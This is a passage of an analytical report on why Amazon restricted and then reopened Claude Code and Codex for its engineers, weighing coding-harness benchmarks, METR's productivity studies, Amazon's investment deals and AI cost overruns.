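*A-CODE-CLI Bench*, by Kalelioğlu, a researcher at the analyst firm AIMultiple, compared 11 command-line agents between June 5 and 8, 2026. Each agent built ten web applications from a single prompt, with default settings and no human help, and all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Automated checks then tested the frontend, which users see, and the backend, which stores the data and applies the rules.

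On the backend checks, Claude Code scored 74.9% and Kiro 64.2%. The open-source agent OpenCode beat both with 77.3%. Claude Code cost $1.83 per task. Kiro's recorded cost was $1.72, but Kalelioğlu considers about $2.23 more realistic because of how Kiro bills users.

A large part of the gap came from one task, a helpdesk system that each agent built three times. Claude Code scored 60% every time. Kiro scored 60% on its first attempt, passed only two steps on the second, and produced a backend that did not start on the third, for an average of 24.4%. If the ten tasks count equally, scoring 60% on all three attempts would have raised Kiro's overall average by about 3.6 points and closed a third of the gap.

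Unreliability is a fault, and an engineer would remember an application that didn't start, but one task repeated three times can't show how often this happens with Kiro. The test's ten tasks are also a better measure of its sample size than its roughly 600 checks per agent, because the checks within a task are closely connected. In the helpdesk task, for example, some agents failed to create a ticket and then failed every later step that needed one.

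The test also had no engineer to review the requirements and design, and Kiro's specifications are supposed to prevent mistakes through that review. The agents built new applications, while much of the work at Amazon involves changing large, old systems, where performance on long jobs matters more. In a second test, Kalelioğlu gave the agents about 112,000 tokens of documents containing 13 invented facts, had them summarize the conversation and deleted the documents. Kiro and Claude Code both retained all 13 facts, while OpenCode retained none.

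An earlier AIMultiple table, from early 2026, instead put Kiro's editor ahead of Claude Code, with combined scores of 0.71 and 0.55. But Kiro was using Claude Opus 4.6 while Claude Code was using the older Opus 4.5, so the difference may have come entirely from the models.

Amazon's engineers could have made the same mistake. Kiro's command-line version launched in November 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Auto, a setting that chooses a model for each task. Kiro added Opus 4.5 a week later. According to Kiro's home page, Auto now takes cost and speed into account as well as quality. Someone who left Kiro on Auto at work and used Opus in Claude Code at home might have blamed Kiro for a difference between the models.

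### What comparisons of other harnesses suggest

Larger studies don't include Kiro, but they give an idea of how big a gap to expect between tools. The Terminal-Bench team has run several Claude models on its command-line test in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, the team's own plain harness. The table gives the verified scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Gap in points |
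|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | 3.6 |

The margins of error overlap in every row, so no single comparison is strong evidence. Claude Code scored higher in all three, which makes a small real advantage likely. But Terminus 2 is a plain harness made for testing, and Kiro, a commercial product, might do better than Terminus 2. The launch results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder successor, include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but not Kiro.

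An anonymous post, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), reported a much larger gap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% in a harness called ForgeCode and 58.0% in Claude Code, from which the post concluded that "the harness is everything." The benchmark's developers later repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had allowed too little time or had instructions that did not match the tests. Claude Code's score with Opus 4.6 then rose to 70.1%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. With the same model, it went from about five points behind another harness, Terminus 2, to about six ahead, so flaws in a benchmark can reverse the order of two harnesses.

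The most careful comparison is Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. They also repeated many runs under the same conditions, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. On the 45 hardest tasks, the result changed for a median of 13% of tasks, both when they switched harnesses and when they reran the same one.

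Claude Code solved 95.1% of 391 easier tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 93.4% for OpenCode and 93.1% for mini-SWE-agent. Other models produced a few large differences, but no harness was best overall. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with one Chinese model and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with another.

Liu and Han also calculated how many tasks such a comparison needs. Researchers would detect a true gap of 12 points only about half the time with 45 tasks, and would need 445 tasks to detect a gap of about five points 80% of the time. The AIMultiple test used ten tasks, so its gap of 10.7 points could easily be much larger or smaller than the true one.

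*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives another reason to expect the harness to have a modest effect. It tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The model's share was probably small because the three models were fairly close in ability, so the harness's small share doesn't mean that harnesses never matter.

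Anthropic may have an advantage in building a harness for its own models. *kw-bench* (2026) found that tools from AI companies contain features that suit the company's own model and can cause problems with other models. Claude Code, for instance, turns PDF pages into images, which works well only with models that read images well. Results on this advantage are mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's GPT models did better in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus 2. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a test of converting old software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.2% in Claude Code and 42.0% in OpenCode, but GPT-5.2 scored 30.4% in Codex and 43.0% in OpenCode.

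If Kiro is like the other harnesses, Claude Code probably scored a few points higher than Kiro when both ran the same Claude model. A gap that small would not justify calling Claude Code "far superior", as dev.ua said some employees did, but scores leave out much of what makes a tool pleasant to use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that three harnesses with similar scores failed in different ways. One usually stopped when it was stuck, another more often handed over wrong solutions, and the third tended to run out of time. An engineer who has to check the work could reasonably strongly prefer one of them.

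Classmethod's *Trying aws-bench's Step Functions Diagnostic Task with 17 Models in Kiro CLI* had 17 models diagnose a fault in an AWS service, three times each. All 51 runs used Kiro, so the results can help a Kiro user choose a model, but they don't show how Kiro compares with Claude Code.

### Whether developers can tell what makes them faster

Some Amazon engineers said Kiro slowed them down, and Amazon said its teams were getting a lot of value from AI. Both claims are based largely on what developers believe about their own work. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, found in 2025 that such beliefs can be badly wrong.

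In that trial, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average. The trial ran between February and June 2025, before Kiro existed, and used much weaker models than today's.

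METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speed-up of about 6% for the whole sample.

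METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. The slowdown reported in 2025 is out of date as a description of current tools.

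The finding about developers' impressions is more durable, but it concerns working with AI compared with working without it. People may be better at comparing two AI tools, because the same error could affect both estimates. Suppose Kiro and Claude Code each save 5% of an engineer's time, and the engineer overestimates both by 30 points. Both then seem to save 35%, so the engineer correctly judges them equally fast. If the engineer enjoys Claude Code more and overestimates it by 40 points, it seems to save 45%, and Kiro wrongly seems slower. METR did not compare tools, so its trials don't show which case is more common.

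Engineers are more reliable about things they can see directly, such as whether an application failed to start, how often the agent interrupted them and whether they threw its code away. Their complaints would have been much stronger evidence if they had included details like these.

### What METR's survey adds

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, while Amazon's engineers were asking for Claude Code. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, which would be remarkable for a tool about a year old if they were a random sample of programmers.

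METR's survey did not use a random sample. METR recruited respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. Of the 349 respondents, 87 were software engineers, and more than a third were academics or PhD students. The survey is good evidence that Claude Code was popular among people who follow AI closely, but not that half of all developers used it. METR's report gives no figure for Kiro, so the survey can't be used to compare the two tools' popularity.

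The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people spend some of the saved time on less important tasks. Users of Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value than others. Those tools may be better, or people who get a lot out of AI may be more likely to choose them.

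METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who reported the largest gains. It could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The survey's threefold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the second trial's figure of about 6%, but some of the difference comes from who took part. The trial lost many of the keenest AI users, while the survey probably attracted them. The survey also relied on participants' opinions instead of timing them. The true average is probably in between.

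Given the benchmarks and the survey, the engineers may also have been partly right. Claude Code was popular with people who could choose their own tools, which is better evidence of appeal than Amazon's adoption figures for Kiro. Claude Code also did better in the one direct test. None of this evidence shows that Kiro made Amazon's engineers slower than they would have been without AI.

### A trial that would settle it

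None of these studies used Amazon's own code. This matters because Amazon's engineers work with internal systems that no public benchmark contains, and Kiro's makers could adapt the tool to those systems in ways an outside company could not. Amazon's unpublished assessment of Codex suggests the company has people who can evaluate coding tools.

A convincing experiment would assign tools at random to whole teams. Teammates review each other's code and share instructions for their agents, so engineers using different tools on one team would influence each other's results. Amazon would first group the teams by type of work, so that neither tool got most of the easy projects. Half the teams in each group would then use Kiro for three months and half Claude Code, with the same Claude model, permissions and review rules.

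Amazon would also need to choose the outcomes before the trial began, so that it could not look at 20 measures afterward and publish only the two that favored Kiro. According to *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says that teams can inflate counts of code and recommends tracking rollbacks (withdrawals of changes that caused problems) and repeated prompts. A sensible main outcome would be the time from starting a piece of work to releasing it, with rollbacks, hours spent on review and cost as secondary outcomes.

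The trial would have to be large. Suppose the change in working time varies between teams with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is only a guess. With *n* teams per tool, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 × 30 × √(2/*n*) points between the two tools at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 12 points with 100 teams per tool and about 6 with 400, which is roughly the gap that the harness studies suggest. At eight engineers per team, 800 teams would be 6,400 people, which a company of Amazon's size could manage.

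Some teams would switch to the other tool. Amazon should still count them under the tool it assigned them, because dropping them would remove the teams that most disliked that tool. Amazon would have less trouble than METR with people refusing to take part, since everyone would have an AI tool. It could also avoid METR's problem of missing tasks by measuring all of a team's work instead of letting engineers choose what to submit.

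At the end, before seeing the results, the engineers could estimate how much time their tool had saved. If the teams with the highest estimates had really become faster, Amazon would have reason to trust its engineers' opinions the next time they ask for a tool, as 1,500 of them did.

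## Investments, cloud contracts and costs behind the policy

Amazon had money at stake in the companies whose tools it was restricting. When DeSantis and Treadwell posted their memo in November 2025, Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and had just agreed to sell OpenAI $38 billion of cloud services. By May 2026, when it opened Claude Code and Codex to its staff, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $75 billion more in the two companies, and they had agreed to buy over $200 billion more of its cloud services.

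No published document links these deals to the rules on coding tools. Their dates and terms can still help test explanations of the policy, because those explanations differ on which tools Amazon would restrict and when.

### The deals

The $8 billion figure comes from Reuters. The rest of the table is based on announcements by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI (2026) and Amazon.

| Date | Amazon invests | AWS sells | Source |
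|---|---|---|---|
| By November 2025 | About $8 billion in Anthropic | | Reuters |
| November 3, 2025 | | $38 billion of computing to OpenAI over seven years | OpenAI |
| February 27, 2026 | $15 billion in OpenAI, plus $35 billion on conditions | $100 billion more to OpenAI over eight years | OpenAI |
| April 20, 2026 | $5 billion in Anthropic, plus up to $20 billion on conditions | Over $100 billion to Anthropic over ten years | Amazon |

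Amazon committed $20 billion of the $75 billion in new investment immediately. The other $55 billion depended on unnamed conditions for OpenAI and "certain commercial milestones" for Anthropic, so Amazon had not put the full $50 billion into OpenAI by the time it allowed Codex.

Little in the announcements concerns coding tools. In November 2025, AWS customers could use OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, through Bedrock, but they could not use OpenAI's leading models there. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI said they would build a Bedrock service for agents that retain context from earlier work. They also planned custom OpenAI models that Amazon's developers could use in customer products. The February announcement did not include Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

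Amazon's April announcement lists Kiro among the AWS products that Claude powers. Amazon also wrote that its engineers "have access to build with Claude models". Engineers could use that access to build products such as a shopping assistant, but it did not include permission to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Amazon gave that permission about two weeks later.

Amazon had a good reason to invest in Anthropic regardless of which coding tools its own engineers used. It invested at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had recently made offers at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's purchases will also help fill AWS's data centers and support Amazon's chip business, since they include up to five gigawatts of its Trainium chips.

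### Why Amazon favored Kiro in November

Amazon's restriction on Claude Code conflicted less than it seems with its part ownership of Anthropic, though TechRepublic found the combination ironic. The investment gave Amazon a reason to want Claude to succeed, but Amazon could pursue that goal and still prefer its own coding tool. It was already promoting Claude Code to AWS customers, who matter far more to Anthropic's sales than Amazon's own engineers do, and engineers who used Kiro were still mostly using Anthropic's models.

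Amazon may have favored Kiro mainly to gain feedback and customers for it. That would have given the company a reason to promote Kiro internally around the time it went on sale, and to discourage direct rivals even when they were safe. The memo came a week after Kiro's general release, and its signers asked for feedback. In February 2026, an Amazon spokesperson explaining why employees should use Kiro also said its "customer growth is rapidly accelerating," The Times of India reported. This motive would also explain why Amazon would sell Claude Code to customers while restricting its use internally.

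This explanation is less convincing for Codex, which Amazon started assessing about three months before Kiro's first preview. Amazon may have rejected Codex in October for reasons unrelated to Kiro, or Kiro's arrival may have changed what managers wanted from the assessment.

Amazon's rule was a poor way to prevent leaks of code and data because it depended on whether the code would go into a live product. An engineer experimenting on a copy of the payment system exposes the same secrets as one fixing the real system. A company worried about leaks would instead base its rule on which code a tool can read and where the model runs.

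Fear that a bad change would reach customers would explain the distinction better, but Kiro carries that risk too. Amazon's security staff may have found a flaw in Claude Code's harness that Bedrock would not have fixed, though nothing published points to one.

Data protection better explains the policy on Codex. OpenAI's leading models were not on Bedrock in October 2025, so an engineer who used them in Codex would have sent Amazon's code to OpenAI.

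Amazon was probably not trying to save money on AI, since it would then have tried to limit how much its engineers used. In the months after the memo, managers pressed engineers to use AI every week, and some employees competed on KiroRank to use the most tokens. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all heavily invested in the technology they urge on their staff.

Moving an engineer from Claude Code to Kiro would not have avoided the cost of running Claude either. In AIMultiple's test, Kiro probably cost somewhat more per task than Claude Code at customers' prices, though it could be cheaper for Amazon internally. The money and staff needed to support each extra tool could help explain why Amazon wanted fewer tools, but not why it kept Kiro, since any tool needs support.

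Amazon may have wanted to avoid depending on Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. It was still willing to depend on Anthropic's models, since it kept Claude in Kiro and then signed a ten-year deal with Anthropic. If every Amazon engineer worked in Claude Code, Anthropic would decide which features they got and which models worked well with them. In Kiro, Amazon can replace Claude with another model while engineers keep their habits and specifications, and it has since added models from other companies.

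Amazon hasn't given independence as a reason, but it is plausible and fits the first explanation, because a company that wants its own harness also needs people to improve it. Reuters mentions a similar motive, which is that Amazon had been fighting a reputation for trailing its competitors in AI tools. A successful Kiro would have helped counter it.

The best-supported reason for the memo is that Amazon wanted to build up Kiro. This fits the signers' words, the memo's date and the treatment of Claude Code. The October decision on Codex may well have had a different reason, which writers overlook when they treat the two as one decision.

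### Why Amazon opened both tools in May

Amazon's spokesperson linked the change to both tools running on AWS. This is a good explanation for Codex, because in November engineers could not have used it with OpenAI's leading models on Bedrock, and by May Amazon was ready to offer it there. Staff got Codex a week after Claude Code, possibly because the newer arrangement took longer to set up.

Running on AWS does not fully explain why Amazon approved Claude Code, because AWS already sold access to it through Bedrock during the restriction. Amazon may have required tools to run on AWS, but something else must have changed before it approved this one.

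Codex's move to Bedrock may have led Amazon to adopt a general rule that engineers could use an outside agent if it ran on Amazon's own cloud. Claude Code would then have qualified automatically. It would also have been awkward to allow Codex, which few engineers had publicly requested, while still restricting Claude Code, which 1,500 employees wanted. Amazon has not announced such a rule. If it later allows other agents soon after they become available on Bedrock, that would be good evidence for one.

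The employee protest probably made managers more willing to change the policy, but it does not explain why they did so in May or why they added Codex. The engineers in the thread asked for Claude Code. If their protest had been the main cause, Amazon would have opened that tool first and fairly quickly, with less reason to include Codex. Amazon opened Claude Code only a week before Codex, and almost three months after Business Insider reported the protest. It had reacted faster to publicity before, when it withdrew Claude Code's "Do Not Use" label after a reporter's question.

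Haughwout's note came about two weeks after the Anthropic deal and less than ten weeks after the OpenAI deal. This timing is only weak evidence of a connection, because Amazon announced three large deals with these companies in under six months. A policy change on almost any date that spring would have come soon after one of them.

Amazon's earlier deals with Anthropic and OpenAI had not led it to open their coding tools to its staff. It already owned a large stake in Anthropic when it restricted Claude Code, and it issued the memo about three weeks after announcing the $38 billion contract with OpenAI. In February, its spokesperson defended the restriction in the same statement that mentioned the "strong strategic partnership with Anthropic". None of the published terms require Amazon to let its staff use either company's coding tool, although the full contracts could include such a requirement.

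The February deal may have mattered indirectly because it made AWS a seller of OpenAI's newer technology. Salespeople had already complained about promoting a tool they couldn't use at work, and they would soon have had the same complaint about a second one.

Amazon had reason to allow outside coding tools if it feared losing engineers to companies with better ones. Garman had said in April that job candidates asked about using Claude Code. In the newsletter headline reporting Amazon's reversal, Orosz also noted that Apple had accidentally revealed its own use of the tool. But Microsoft was taking Claude Code away from thousands of its developers in May, so competition for engineers did not lead every company to loosen its policy.

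Kiro was also in a stronger position by May. It had been on general sale for almost six months, and most of Amazon's engineers had at least tried it. If the restriction was meant to help a new product get started, Amazon needed it less by then. This would explain why Amazon kept recommending Kiro after it stopped restricting rival tools, but not why it made the change in May in particular.

Amazon most likely changed the policy when it did because Codex had arrived on Bedrock, and it probably included Claude Code mainly because of pressure from staff. The date when Amazon began preparing the change would be a good test of this explanation. A start in February, just after the protest, would favor employee pressure, while a start in late April would favor the deals or the work on Codex.

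### Microsoft's opposite course

Microsoft, which sells GitHub Copilot, is the closest comparison to Amazon. In December 2025 it gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, which relies on reporting by The Verge. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft expands internal use of Claude Code across major engineering teams* reported in January 2026 that the trial included designers and product managers who did not write code for a living.

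Microsoft's CoreAI team, which works on AI tools for developers, had been testing Claude Code for several months, according to LeadDev's *Why Microsoft engineers are using Claude Code* (2026). Microsoft then asked engineers in Experiences and Devices, the division behind Windows, Outlook and Teams, to install and test it too.

The engineers liked Claude Code a lot, and many preferred it to Copilot CLI, Microsoft's command-line agent. In May 2026 Microsoft decided to cancel most of the Claude Code licenses in its Experiences and Devices division by the end of June and move developers there to Copilot CLI. They could still use Anthropic's models inside Copilot CLI, so Microsoft, like Amazon in November, was mainly asking its engineers to change coding tools rather than models.

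Microsoft's official reason for cancelling Claude Code was that it could work with GitHub to fit Copilot CLI to its own code and security requirements. Rajesh Jha, the division's head, told staff this and said Claude Code had been "an important part of that learning." Unnamed sources told The Verge that cost also mattered, because Microsoft's financial year ended on June 30 and cancellations would reduce its expenses. The Miami Herald wrongly attributed the cost explanation to Microsoft. Both reasons are plausible, and the timing supports the sources' account.

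Jha's argument closely resembles the November memo's. Both companies wanted their engineers to help improve a tool the company also sells, which makes it more likely that this was Amazon's real motive too. But Microsoft let its engineers compare the tools before it chose its own, Copilot CLI, even though that tool still lacked some of Claude Code's features, according to The Decoder.

Amazon and Microsoft may also face different costs. When an Amazon engineer uses Claude Code through Bedrock, the work runs on Amazon's own cloud, so some of the money stays within the company. Microsoft was paying Anthropic for licenses. The published reports do not include either company's price, so the effect of cost on their decisions is unknown.

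The comparison is also limited because Microsoft's cancellations were in one division, whereas Amazon's decision in May applied to all corporate employees. Headlines that contrast "Microsoft" with "Amazon" obscure this difference in scope.

### What open access costs

Amazon has not published what it spends on Claude Code, Codex or Kiro for its own staff. As a rough guide, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* reports that companies pay an average of about $13 per developer for each day of Claude Code use, or $150 to $250 a month. For 90% of users, the cost stays below $30 per day of use.

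The table applies the monthly range to the earlier estimates of Amazon's technical workforce, as if everyone in each group used Claude Code at the average rate.

| Group | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at AWS | 20,000 | $36 million to $60 million |
| Software engineers at Amazon, 2022 | 35,000 | $63 million to $105 million |
| All technical roles at Amazon, 2022 | 70,000 | $126 million to $210 million |

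Amazon's cost is probably lower, because these are prices for outside customers and Amazon supplies the computing itself. Allowing Claude Code also adds less than the full amount, since an engineer who switches from Kiro stops using tokens there. The extra cost comes from engineers who use more AI in total.

Even $105 million a year would be only about 1% of the average of $10 billion a year that Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS. Amazon was therefore unlikely to base its relationship with Anthropic on the cost of its engineers' coding tools, or to sign a deal of that size to get them, though the cost is still large enough for a manager to care about.

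*Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) linked Microsoft's cancellations to the claim that AI costs more than human employees. At $250 a month, a coding agent costs far less than the engineer who uses it. That may not be true for someone who runs many agents day and night, and such users create most of the financial risk.

After exceeding its AI budget, Uber responded to that risk by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limit is at least six times Anthropic's average, so it would affect only unusually heavy users. An employee who reaches it in Claude Code can continue in Cursor, because each tool has its own budget. Uber's policy controls spending without favoring one tool. Amazon could have done the same in November if cost had been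 its main concern.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI. It warns that a large company can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens without getting software any faster if it misjudges who keeps using the tools and what they produce.

Amazon's advice on heavy token use changed over the year. In the November 2025 guide that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, AWS told customers that high token use "correlates with high productivity" and suggested a dashboard with a leaderboard of the people who used the most tokens. By the following October, after KiroRank, Amazon was warning its engineers that treating token use as a target can drive up costs, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk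 Backfiring* (2026).

### The overspending cases of July 2026

At a staff meeting on July 28, 2026, senior Amazon engineers described several AI projects that had cost far more than planned. They said mistakes that used to be "trivially cheap" had become "catastrophically expensive". The Financial Times reported on the meeting two days later.

| Project | Reported sum | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
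| Matching author details with product listings | $1.8 million | It ran 860% over budget, took five months to detect, and failed |
| A financial auditing tool | $541,000 | Unexpected costs |
| A system to speed up deliveries | $134,000 | Extra costs that took over two weeks to detect |

PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* (2026) describes the first two cases, and TechSpot adds how long the third went unnoticed.

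Most of these cases do not appear to be evidence about coding tools. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* (2026) wrongly describes one as coding. Amazon was using Claude Sonnet, a model, to match authors with listings in its store, and no account mentions Claude Code. The delivery system also appears to have been a product that used AI while it ran. The auditing tool is less clear, because the reports describe unexpected costs from building it, which could include the cost of coding agents.

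The engineers said the overspending came from moving tasks from conventional programming to AI models, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects*. An ordinary program can compare millions of names for very little money, but running a model incurs a charge for every token each time.

A program that checks 20 million listings might send the model 2,000 tokens for each one and get 200 back. At the AWS guide's example prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, each check would cost 0.9 cents and the whole job $180,000. If a mistake made the program check every listing ten times, the bill would rise to $1.8 million. The real mistake may have been quite different, but the reported overrun implies a similar budget, about $190,000.

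A coding agent can waste money in much the same way, for example by running the same failing test all night, but an engineer at the keyboard will often notice. A program running in the background can go on for months if nobody has set a limit.

Amazon told PYMNTS that the newspaper was "cherry-picking small, isolated examples" and that its teams were still learning how to control costs. (Tom's Hardware wrongly attributes this reply to an internal presentation.) The sums total only about $2.5 million, which is little for a company with more than $181 billion in quarterly revenue. But the engineers who presented them told colleagues that the overspending was not a one-time problem, and a senior employee told the Financial Times that it was hard to tell what anything involving AI cost. That difficulty would also affect the budget for coding tools.

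Amazon was already selling some ways to reduce AI costs. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) lists cheaper models, batch discounts, reuse of earlier computation and automatic routing of requests. These would have made the author-matching job cheaper, but a program stuck in a loop can run up a large bill even at discounted prices. A spending limit or an early alert would have helped more. Amazon's engineers were working on automated limits in July, and AWS announced new cost controls and model routing for Bedrock on December 1, according to *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026).

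An AWS guide from the same month as the memo explains how to give each Claude Code developer a monthly token quota, total their use every 15 minutes and send an alert when someone passes a threshold. With such a system, Amazon could notice an engineer's runaway agent within the hour. A quota for each developer would not have caught the author-matching job if that program was running without anyone using a coding tool, as seems likely.
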